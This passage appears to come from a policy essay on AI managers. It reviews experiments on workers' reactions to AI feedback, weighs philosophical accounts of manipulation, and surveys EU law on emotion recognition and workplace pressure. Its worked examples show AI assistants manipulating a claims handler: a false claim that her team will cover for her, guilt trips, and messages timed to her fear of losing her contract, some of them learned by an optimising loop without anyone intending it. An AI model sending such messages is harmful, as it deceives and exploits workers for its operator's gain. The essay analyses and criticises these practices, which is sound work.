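People can also resent having an AI manager at all. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five experiments, some with a live manager built on GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management felt lower in status and reported more negative emotions. These seem to be the experiments by Raveendhran and co-authors in Darden's *Robots at the helm*, who also asked whether people would think a colleague's work was more routine if the colleague had an AI boss. So people may take a low rating from software calmly and still find it demeaning to work for software. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* hypothesizes that criticism from a human leader causes more shame than criticism from an AI. This is plausible because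 it is hard to feel ashamed in front of something you believe has no opinion.

### Hiding the AI, getting used to it, giving it a body

If the discount depends on knowing that the source is an AI, an employer can avoid it by not telling anyone. In a field experiment with employees, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021, *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*) separated the effect of AI-generated feedback from the effect of knowing that it came from an AI. The AI's feedback made employees more productive, presumably because it was better feedback, but telling them that it came from an AI made them less productive. The AI of that time analysed data and recommended improvements but couldn't chat. Later experiments with language models have mostly confirmed that the AI label matters, but few of them took place inside a company.

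In the model, hiding the AI raises φ, which makes its kindness more effective and its unfairness more damaging. Employers therefore have a reason to hide the AI if they want warmth to motivate workers, and to reveal it if they want workers to accept low pay. The Minecraft results fit the second point. When a human delivered AI-influenced ratings, workers' sense of fairness again depended closely on whether the rating met their expectations.

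It may be getting harder to hide that an AI is an AI. In Ju and Aral's experiment, 94.5 per cent of the people with an AI partner identified it as one without being told, although this figure includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale. By the same rule, about 42 per cent of the people with a human partner also suspected an AI. Rubin and colleagues found that people felt less empathy in a message labelled as human if they suspected AI had helped to write it. A team leader's sincere thanks may therefore lose some of their value once her staff know that she has an AI assistant.

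It's unclear whether the discount fades as people get used to AI. After a week, Abel and colleagues' volunteers still thought the AI less fair and less effective, even when it had rated them highly. But Tong and colleagues found that telling employees about the AI did less harm among those who had been with the company longer. Those employees may just have felt more secure in their jobs, rather than having more experience with AI.

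There is even less evidence on voice. The Minecraft managers were silent, and Ju and Aral's agent typed. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) varied the appearance of an AI manager that awarded a bonus in a game, secretly at random. It measured people's opinions of the manager, not their effort. The closest evidence comes from studies in the 2010s of whether people would obey robots.

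In the best-known of these studies, Cormier and colleagues (2013) had a person or a small talking robot tell participants to keep renaming computer files by hand, a job designed to be very dull. Participants could leave whenever they liked, but the experimenter or robot urged them to continue if they tried to stop. Twelve of the 14 people with a human experimenter lasted the full 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 with the robot, so the robot had less authority than the human but still kept nearly half of its participants working. In a simulated fire by Robinette and colleagues (2016), all 26 participants followed a robot guide, including those who had just watched it get lost.

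The groups were so small that these results are only suggestive, and the robots followed scripts or had a hidden human operator. Research has since moved on to software that does the evaluating itself. This makes the experiments more realistic, but using a screen makes them less so, because a message on a screen is much easier to ignore than a robot in the room. A headset assistant such as Burger King's Patty is somewhere in between, and none of the experiments above tested anything like it.

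### From a forty-minute task to a job

Most participants in these experiments could ignore a bad manager. A volunteer who disliked the AI judge could write for 40 seconds less and lose nothing. The Minecraft players, 70 per cent of them men and on average 26 years old, were paid a fixed fee and would never meet their manager again. The claims handler, whose contract is up for renewal, has more to lose by working less. She might instead react to an AI manager by looking for another job, which no short online task can measure.

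*AI and jobs* reports an experiment somewhat closer to ordinary paid work, run on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers managed by an AI didn't differ significantly from those managed by a human in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to work for the same employer again. This may be because pay and the task matter much more than the boss, or because people who do piecework for strangers online are used to working largely without a boss.

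The tolerance that Dong and colleagues found is the result most likely to change in a real workplace. Their workers couldn't talk to one another, so nobody under the rule-based AI learned that people with human managers were earning 11 cents more a round. Employees compare their pay and ratings. A low score that seems impartial at first may seem much less so once the claims handler hears that the next team, which still has a human supervisor, got better scores for the same work.

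## When does motivating a worker become manipulation?

Even if an experiment showed that an AI's praise raised output by 17 per cent, an employer would still have to ask whether praise was a fair way to get the extra work. Philosophers usually approach this by comparing manipulation with rational persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She could offer overtime pay, or point out that customers shop later on long summer days, so staying late would bring in more commission. Both are persuasion, because she openly gives the staff reasons and leaves the choice to them. She could also threaten to fire anyone who goes home, which is coercion if they have no acceptable alternative.

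Suppose she makes the same threat but has no power to fire anybody. The staff know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how, and Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation. Few would disagree, since she is lying. A message like "I'm proud of you" is harder to classify because it contains no lie about the job.

### Four accounts and their counterexamples

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you, but they aren't manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing and weigh it up. If friends know that you worry about your weight and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol for you to find, they are manipulating you, even though you end up doing what you think best. By the same reasoning, Susser and colleagues don't count Uber's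 prompts to keep driving toward an earnings goal as manipulative, because drivers could see the prompts and Uber hardly targeted them at individuals. Susser and colleagues would worry if Uber secretly matched the goals to drivers' unpaid bills.

The best counterexample is an open guilt trip. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels guilty and cancels. Mike hides nothing, yet most people would call this manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can't resist an open guilt trip has been coerced, and someone who can resist it but doesn't has simply acted on a bad reason. That reply seems too simple. A tired worker who gives in to the tenth plea could have refused,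 but it would be odd to blame only her poor reasoning.

Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. On that view, an employer could keep sending guilt trips and deal with the problem by training staff to spot them.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do to the other person's mind. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. The influencer's own view of what the other person should believe, want or feel determines that setting, so a sincere influencer doesn't manipulate, however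 mistaken they are.

This makes Janice's father a problem for Noggle too, because in Barnhill's story Mike thinks that Janice *should* feel extremely guilty. On Noggle's account, a manager who sincerely believed that good employees never leave on time could also make people feel guilty every evening without manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts such results and says that we can criticise sincere people for other faults, such as selfishness. His reply is consistent but doesn't help the employees much.

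Others define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), explains why this is hard to make precise. If "bypassing" means the influence never enters a person's thinking, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, hardly anything counts as manipulation, and guilt trips certainly don't. If it means influencing someone by any means other than giving reasons, then frightening pictures on cigarette packets and dressing smartly for a job interview count too.

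A fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Its standard example is a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account fits nagging and guilt trips well, but it misses tricks that involve no pressure, such as drawing someone's attention away from a relevant fact. It also seems too broad. A supervisor who announces that whoever misses Friday's deadline will get the dullest files next week is pressuring people, but this is ordinary management. Joel Rudinow, one of the first philosophers to write about the subject, therefore counted pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness.

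These disagreements affect tests of AI systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as deliberately getting round or weakening someone's capacity to reason, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises influence without a person's full awareness. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, has a category called emotional blackmail that covers using guilt to imply that refusing will "waste team efforts", with no exception for cases where this is true. The same message could therefore pass one test and fail another, so a supplier's assurance that its product doesn't manipulate people means little unless the supplier defines manipulation.

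### Emotions that fit the facts

Emotions often help people see what matters, which is a reason not to ban emotional appeals at work altogether, even though a ban would be simpler. Noggle's example is someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle doesn't count this as manipulation, because the listener ends up with a more accurate view of the situation.

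Suppose the claims handler's AI assistant tells her that a family has been living in a hotel since a flood and can't go home until she approves their claim. If this is true, sympathy and some urgency fit the facts. Fear fits when she is about to miss a legal deadline, and pride when she has done a difficult job well. A manager who kept these things from her to avoid stirring up emotion would leave her less well informed.

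But a true and moving fact can still mislead if the software overemphasizes it. If the assistant holds its saddest files until five minutes before her shift ends, each family's story may be true, but the timing makes tonight seem exceptional. In Noggle's terms, the emotion makes something more salient than its relevance warrants.

### What changes when the influencer is an employer

An employer has authority, like the doctor in the pressure example. Part of the claims handler's job is to do what her employer reasonably asks, so she may read "I'd hate for us to miss the target" as an instruction, whereas she could take the same words from a friend as an expression of feeling.

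Unlike a companion-app user, she also can't stop using the software without losing wages she needs. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, is willing to call it coercion when an employer tells someone to work Saturdays or be fired. Susser and colleagues point out that someone with other job prospects may be able to resist a threat of dismissal, while someone without them can't resist the same threat.

The employer also gains from the extra effort and sets the software's goals. An adviser who frightens a client into seeing a doctor may be overbearing, but the client gets the benefit. When guilt keeps the claims handler at her desk for another unpaid hour, the insurer gets most of the benefit. That makes the insurer a poor judge of whether the message is for her own good, though it doesn't prove that the message is manipulative.

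Employment also makes some influence more acceptable. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. The claims handler expected targets, feedback and the occasional pep talk when she took the job, but she didn't agree to software that looks for moments when she is frightened. Her job doesn't cover her evenings either, so an emotional push that would be unremarkable during her shift needs more justification after it ends.

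### Five questions

An employer can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition. Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics it often matters less whether an influence counts as manipulation than which feature of it makes people object. The four accounts, together with the facts of employment, suggest five features to look for:

1. **Is the message true?** This includes what it implies, and what it tells her about the sender.
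2. **Does she know how the software chose it?** She needn't know the mathematics, but she should know if it picks messages for their effect on her output.
3. **Does the feeling fit the facts?** It should be an appropriate reaction, and no stronger than the situation calls for.
4. **Does it target a weakness?** Fear, loneliness and exhaustion are obvious examples.
5. **Could she refuse without cost?** The cost may be a lower rating or a worse shift, not only dismissal.

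The questions differ in weight, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. A deliberate falsehood is almost enough by itself to make an appeal manipulative, and so is a secret rule that targets a weakness. What a worker stands to lose by refusing proves little alone, since refusing an ordinary instruction also has consequences, but it makes every other fault more serious.

| | A: "You closed 42 claims today, six above your average" | B: "I'm proud of you and I'd hate for us to miss the target" | C: "Your team will have to cover for you if you log off now" | D: B, sent only when she seems afraid of losing her contract |
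|---|---|---|---|---|
| True? | Yes | Nobody can check the feelings | No | As for B |
| Method known? | Yes, if it comes every evening | Probably not | No | No |
| Feeling fits? | Yes | Pride may; guilt towards software probably doesn't | No | Her fear may, but it has little to do with tonight's claims |
| Targets a weakness? | No | Not hers in particular | Her loyalty to colleagues | Yes |
| Free to refuse? | It asks for nothing | Depends on the sender's power | Yes, but she thinks her team will pay for it | Perhaps, but she may not dare |

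Message A is harmless unless the assistant sends it only on good days, which gives her a flattering picture of her work. Such selection can change how people feel. Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook changed which posts 689,003 users saw for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves, although the posts they saw came from real people. Selective praise for real achievements is a mild case, and telling her that the message comes only on good days would remove most of the objection.

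Message C is manipulative on almost any account. It gives the worker a false belief, makes her feel guilt that the situation doesn't warrant, and influences her in a way she misunderstands. Only the strictest version of the "bypassing reason" account would exclude it, because she reasons well from a false premise, and that exclusion is a good argument against the strict version.

D is nearly as clear. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "worthless", so that advertisers could reach them. Facebook denied that it offered such targeting, but Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice described would be manipulative. In a similar example from Noggle, Jill is worried about lay-offs at work. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the lay-offs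 so that anxiety will make her give in. The software in D doesn't need to mention the contract, because it waits until the worker is already worried about it.

If the insurer objects that her fear *is* relevant because this month's totals affect who gets a new contract, it should openly tell everyone that they do. The software might also misread her, so that she receives an ordinary B on a day when she isn't afraid. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation happens only if it succeeds, but they call a strategy a "manipulative practice" if one should expect it to result in manipulation. The second standard is better for an employer, because an employer controls what it sends but not how each worker reacts.

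### The disagreement over message B

On the hidden-influence account, whether B is manipulative depends on where the message came from. Its words are in plain view, and if the worker recognises a clumsy guilt trip, Susser and colleagues would say nobody has manipulated her. But they also say that people depend on reliable assumptions about why they are shown things, and that hidden influence undermines these assumptions. A worker normally assumes that praise is a response to her work. If the software sent B because that wording had produced the most closed claims, her assumption is wrong. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by chatbots, similarly looks for covert optimisation towards an objective the user has no reason to suspect. The worker knows the insurer wants claims closed, though, so only the use of her feelings to achieve this is hidden.

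On Noggle's account, whether a message manipulates the worker depends on what the people behind it think. A designer who believes that good work deserves warm words, and that she should care about the team's target, is sincere, while one who thinks it makes no sense to feel guilty about disappointing software, but counts on her guilt anyway, is manipulating her. On the pressure account, the answer depends on who sends B. It is a slightly awkward remark from an assistant with no say over her job, but if the sender is an agent that helps decide on her contract, it closely resembles the case of the doctor who will be upset.

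B is most reasonably considered manipulative when the insurer relies on her misunderstanding it, or when the sender has power over her contract. Otherwise it is insincere, which is a much smaller fault. Deleting "I'm proud of you" and "I'd hate" would leave "Good work today. We're three claims short of the target", which is all she needs to know.

### Three defences of emotional appeals

Human managers also manipulate workers, for example when a team leader invents a burden on colleagues to keep someone at work. This is a reason to hold managers and AI agents to the same standard, but it doesn't make the practice acceptable. Choosing the more effective message can also be wrong, even though any message will affect people's feelings somehow. The Stanford entry makes a similar point with the example of a crowded subway carriage. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't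 entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

Emotional appeals from software also differ from those made by a human manager. A manager may notice once that somebody is anxious and take advantage of it, but software can monitor every worker for anxiety all day and record which words worked on each. A manager can also feel real pride in someone, and she risks her reputation if she turns out to be insincere.

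An AI's emotional appeals can influence workers even if they know it has no feelings and so aren't deceived, although people do discount kind words from software. Klenk gives the invented example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly why she is seeing the adverts, yet she begins to doubt her decision. In a real case, users of companion apps said polite goodbyes to a clingy chatbot.

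The objection also covers only one of the things a worker might be wrong about. The claims handler may be certain that her assistant feels nothing and still not know that D reaches her only on her worst days. Believing that nobody meant anything by it can also benefit the employer, as the muted reactions to low pay from an AI in the Minecraft experiment suggest.

Some warm messages probably improve morale, so banning them all would harm workers. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is among the most detailed on the subject, argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because small manipulations calm people's insecurities and make social life easier. Sunstein also thinks a manipulative act can be good, for example when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health. A rule against every insincere pleasantry would make workplaces less friendly for no benefit.

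But few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person being manipulated. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to object even to well-meant manipulation. It fails to respect a person's autonomy, and it replaces her choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about her life. The insurer may believe that an extra hour will cheer the worker up by bringing her closer to the target, without knowing that she has a sick daughter at home.

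The five questions leave plenty of room for warmth. An assistant can congratulate her on handling a difficult case, pass on thanks that her team leader really gave, or suggest a break. An employer that cites morale can test that motive by asking whether it would keep sending a message that made people happier but didn't raise output. If it wouldn't, morale isn't the reason for sending it. Software built to improve morale would aim to improve workers' own reports of how they feel, whereas the loop described earlier aims to increase the number of closed claims.

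### Can software manipulate without intending to?

The loop could arrive at D without anyone at the insurer having thought of it. Noggle's account of manipulation and that of Susser and colleagues both require an intention, so under either it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated the claims handler. One response is to drop the requirement, but then it is hard to explain why gloomy weather doesn't manipulate people. Another is to conclude that there was no manipulation, which would reward employers for not looking at what their software sends. Some philosophers take a middle position and call such influence "manipulation-like".

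On Klenk's more useful account, a manipulator tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously.

The loop's rule fits this description closely, because nothing in it depends on whether the message gives the worker a good reason to carry on. As the philosopher Claudia Mills wrote of manipulators, "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". An insurer that uses such a loop wants more closed claims and leaves the method to the software, so it meets both of Klenk's conditions without wanting to mislead anyone. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls this risk "unwitting manipulation".

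The weakness of Klenk's account is its breadth. It counts even a parent who hurries a toddler out of the door with a song as manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. His account can therefore show that an employer is manipulating its staff even if it isn't scheming, but deciding how much that matters requires something like the five questions.

Responsibility is easier to assign than intention, because several companies could have foreseen the result and changed it. The company that trained the model may know from tests that the model uses guilt when given a target. The supplier of the assistant wrote the selection rule and could have excluded certain messages. The insurer chose the number to maximise, gave the software to people on temporary contracts and keeps the logs. Marcia Baron, another philosopher of manipulation, argues that wanting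 someone to do something and being reckless about the means can be enough for manipulation. That describes any of these companies if it had good reason to expect the problem and didn't check.

If the model made up message C and nobody knew it was false, then nobody lied, and on the first evening the insurer may have been at most negligent. The supplier, though, could have made the assistant check the rota before mentioning colleagues. If the claims handler complains and the message goes out again the next day, the insurer has chosen to keep it. The manager who told researchers that responsibility lay with the technology was wrong. The supplier and the developer may share the blame, but the claims handler should be able to take her complaint to the insurer, which can stop the messages, correct her record and pay her for the extra hours.

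## What does European Union law forbid?

If the insurer ignores the claims handler's complaint about message C, she will need a law to rely on. No European Union law bans emotional appeals at work as such, but several restrict parts of what her assistant does. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans some ways of reading emotions and some kinds of manipulation. Data protection law limits what the insurer may do with information about her, and health and safety law makes the insurer responsible for preventing harm from stress. A further law protects people who work through apps, such as food couriers, and its rules on emotional data are much stricter than any that protect office staff.

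### Reading emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, the main reasons for the ban are that the technology is unreliable and that workers and students are in a weak position to object to it.

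The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* goes through them in detail. The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, as any physical or virtual space where people work, and include recruitment. The Dutch data protection authority also includes working from home. The guidelines count attitudes as emotions, so that suppliers can't escape the ban by changing a label. But pain and fatigue don't count, so the ban doesn't cover a device that warns a lorry driver she is falling asleep. It also doesn't cover software that detects a smile or a raised voice, unless the software infers an emotion from it.

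If a Burger King in Brussels used the company's headset assistant, Patty, to count how often employees say "thank you", the software would not be inferring their emotions. If it also rated how friendly they sounded, the restaurant would probably break the ban, because friendliness is an attitude and the software would be inferring it from their voices.

Under the guidelines, the medical exception covers therapeutic uses only if the product is a certified medical device, and it doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers uses that protect life and health, not property, and an employer can't reuse the data for anything else. The insurer therefore couldn't defend message D by calling the software behind it a wellbeing tool.

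The guidelines also contain an exception that isn't in the Act. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided that the results aren't shared with human resources and can't affect anyone's assessment, promotion or working relationship. This makes some practical sense, since a worker might want to know that she sounds impatient. But the Act allows exceptions only for medical or safety reasons, and the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, so an employer who relies on them is taking a risk. The conditions would also be hard to meet in a small team, where the person who trains a worker often appraises her too.

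Other cases are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban may or may not cover software with a different main purpose, such as a tool that transcribes meetings and also labels the speakers' moods. Call centres may still use AI to detect angry customers, but the same software can also pick up the employee's voice. In such cases, the guidelines only require the employer to ensure that the software does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards.

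### Written text

The largest gap in the ban is that, under the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning personal data produced by technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from a person's voice, face or typing rhythm, but not from the words they type.

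The legality of message D therefore depends on how the assistant detects the claims handler's fear. The insurer breaks the ban if the assistant listens for a tremor in her voice or measures how hesitantly she types, but not if it infers the fear from a question she typed into the chat, such as "When do they decide on renewals?" The assistant can also use her slow afternoon and the 11 days left on her contract, because her work log, like the text of her question, isn't biometric. Using a transcript of her calls is probably lawful too, because it no longer contains the sound of her voice.

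Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use such data because of the preamble and the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. A court could disagree and extend the ban to systems that analyse text, since an employer has just as much power over a worker whose messages it reads as over one whose face it films. But the preamble explains the ban by describing systems that use biometric data, and a court would probably hesitate to extend a ban with such large fines any further. The Commission's interpretation seems more likely to survive, though it weakens workers' protection by letting suppliers avoid the ban if they switch to data that isn't biometric.

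A court could also narrow the ban. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the guidelines follow the AI Act. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the Act's preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. A call centre can identify a worker from her login, so it doesn't need her voice to do so. If a court applied the stricter definition, the ban might not cover some software that scores tone of voice.

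Regulators can reject a new label for an emotion, but a learning loop may not label emotions at all. It stores a worker's state as a row of numbers, which may contain nothing that a regulator could recognise as an emotion. The insurer could then argue that its software predicts closed claims, not feelings.

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Message C, which falsely tells the claims handler that her team will have to cover for her, looks clearly deceptive, but it would have to meet these other conditions to be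 banned.

C probably meets the conditions about her decision, because she stays for a reason that doesn't exist. Significant harm is harder to show. If she stays once for an unpaid hour that would otherwise have earned her €15, the loss isn't significant. If C keeps her for an hour on each of 220 working days, she loses €3,300 a year, and her health may suffer too. Under the Act's preamble, harm can be psychological or financial and can build up over time, but the Act sets no threshold amount. One false message is therefore almost certainly lawful under this article, but a year of them may not be.

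The word "purposefully" doesn't necessarily excuse a loop that learned by itself to use guilt, because the ban covers AI that has either the objective or the *effect* of distorting behaviour. Under the preamble, nobody need have intended the harm, and the guidelines recognise that a model can pick up manipulative techniques in training. The Act therefore goes further than the philosophical accounts that require an intention. It also goes further than the hidden-influence account, because the preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. An open guilt trip could therefore fall under the ban if it caused enough harm.

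Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It doesn't require deception. The fear that message D targets is not a listed vulnerability, but the insecure job behind it might count as an economic situation. The preamble's example of such a situation is extreme poverty. The guidelines add temporary unemployment and heavy debt, but exclude states that anyone may experience, such as loneliness. A temporary contract 11 days from its end falls between these examples. The insurer's position would be much weaker if the software also used a record of the worker's request for an advance on her wages.

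The claims handler would also struggle to prove that a message changed what she did, since she can't know when she would otherwise have gone home. If the loop sends D on only some evenings, the insurer's logs could show D's average effect on the number of claims closed. They couldn't prove that D changed what she did on a particular evening, but a regulator needs to show only that harm was reasonably likely. She can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. The Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to claim her €3,300 under other laws.

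### High-risk systems and the duty to disclose

Most AI for managing staff is lawful, but the Act classes much of it as high-risk and attaches duties to it. The employment category covers AI intended for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitoring and evaluating performance. An assistant that only sorts files isn't in this category. It probably becomes high-risk if the insurer starts using its tally to decide whose contract to renew, and the insurer may also take on the supplier's duties because it changed the assistant's purpose.

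Suppliers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. None of these duties forbids a particular message. The logs matter most for covert emotional steering, because they could show who received message D and on which days.

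These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's proposal postponed the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers probably have about another year. In May 2026, the package also removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*). This change affects a forklift driver whose brakes rely on AI, but not staff in an insurer's office. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the rules on machinery.

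Article 50 requires suppliers to design AI that deals directly with people so that those people know from the first contact that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission's proposal did not change that date.

If Luna, the AI manager in San Francisco, had been recruiting in the EU under this rule, it would have had to tell applicants at the start of the phone call that it was an AI, without waiting for them to ask. It might still have been able to leave this out of its job advert, since reading an advert isn't a direct interaction. The rule covers Mona, which interviews baristas in Stockholm, and a "manager clone" that chats with the claims handler in her team leader's style. It probably doesn't cover a team leader who copies a message from an AI and sends it herself.

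Disclosure would stop an employer from passing an agent off as human to make its praise more effective. It does little about message D, because Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the claims handler why her assistant sent her a kind message that day.

### Stronger rules for couriers

Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) bars platforms from using automated monitoring and decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of someone who works through them. A separate clause bars platforms from using these systems to infer that state from any other personal data.

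This wording doesn't mention biometric data, so a delivery platform can't infer a courier's fear from her chat messages or her voice. The courier doesn't have to show deception or harm, and the article lists no medical or safety exception. The article also protects the self-employed and applies to simple rule-based software that may fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

Article 7 also sets two limits that would hamper a learning loop. Platforms can't process data about couriers' private conversations, including those with colleagues and representatives, or collect data about couriers while they are neither working nor offering to work. A platform therefore couldn't track a courier's mood during her evening off and use it to time a call back to work.

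Such a broad ban could block uses that help workers. Suppose a courier types "I'm scared to go back there" into the app after a customer threatens her. Read literally, Article 7 might stop the platform's monitoring software from recording her fear, even to send her elsewhere. The platform could avoid the problem by passing the message to a person, which she would probably want anyway.

Many emotional appeals don't require data about workers' emotions, so Article 7 doesn't cover them. When Uber told a driver he was $10 short of $330, it used only his earnings data. Article 12 may cover such prompts, because it forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their mental health. It fits repeated guilt messages better than anything in the AI Act does, but office staff have no close equivalent. It also protects only couriers who count as employees,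 and platforms treat most couriers as self-employed. The directive tries to change this by presuming that couriers are employees where a platform controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

Few couriers can rely on any of this yet. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, and unions warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and about ten governments had finished consultations or published plans.

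Others were much further behind. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, and that France's labour minister had said France would be late. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

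The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A courier in Berlin generally can't sue a platform for breaking Article 7 until Germany passes a law, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The Commission can take late governments to court. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in protecting whistle-blowers, but such fines don't go to the people who work through apps, who number about 43 million in the EU according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

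### Data protection and Budapest Bank

The GDPR applies to both office workers and couriers, and it covers text. Whatever the assistant stores about the claims handler is personal data, including a guess that she is afraid. The insurer needs a lawful ground for using these data, has to tell her what it uses them for, and has to treat her fairly. It would have trouble meeting these requirements for message D, which works best if she doesn't know how her data are being used.

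Her consent wouldn't solve the problem, because consent has to be free and few people on temporary contracts feel free to refuse their employer. The European Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 on algorithmic management calls free consent "highly unlikely" in such an unequal relationship. The insurer would probably have to argue instead that its legitimate interest in closing claims outweighs her interest in keeping her feelings private.

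Hungary's data protection authority considered a similar argument in 2022. Budapest Bank was using AI to analyse recordings of customer-service calls, including the speakers' emotions, and to choose which dissatisfied customers to ring back. The authority found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles. It fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the time, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. It also required a separate balancing of interests for employees, because they are subordinate to the bank.

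The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the information drawn from people's voices as ordinary personal data and didn't explicitly class it as biometric. This makes the decision more useful to workers, because its reasoning doesn't depend on the distinction between biometric and other data that exempts text from the AI Act's ban. A bank that can't justify inferring an employee's emotions from her voice would need a good explanation of why inferring them from her messages is any different.

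But the decision is weaker than a ban. It binds one bank in one country, and another authority could balance the interests differently for an employer that informs its staff properly. The GDPR also regulates how employers use personal data rather than how much pressure they put on workers. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or excessive pressure. Message B, for example, goes to the whole office every evening and needs hardly any personal data.

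Fines under the GDPR can be large. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The case did not involve emotions, but a company deciding whether to read its workers' feelings will probably give more weight to that fine than to Budapest Bank's.

### Stress as a safety risk

Health and safety law covers the effects of a message on people, so it is the most natural place to deal with B and C. A 1989 directive requires employers to protect workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work and to assess the risks in advance. If nightly guilt messages exhaust a team, the insurer is responsible, even if every message is true and the software doesn't read anyone's emotions.

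*Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that EU law refers to psychosocial risks only implicitly, that no EU instrument sets requirements for preventing them, and that national rules differ widely. A labour inspector who finds an unguarded saw knows what to order, but there is no comparable EU standard for an AI assistant that tells workers it would hate to miss the target. Any resulting exhaustion also takes months to show.

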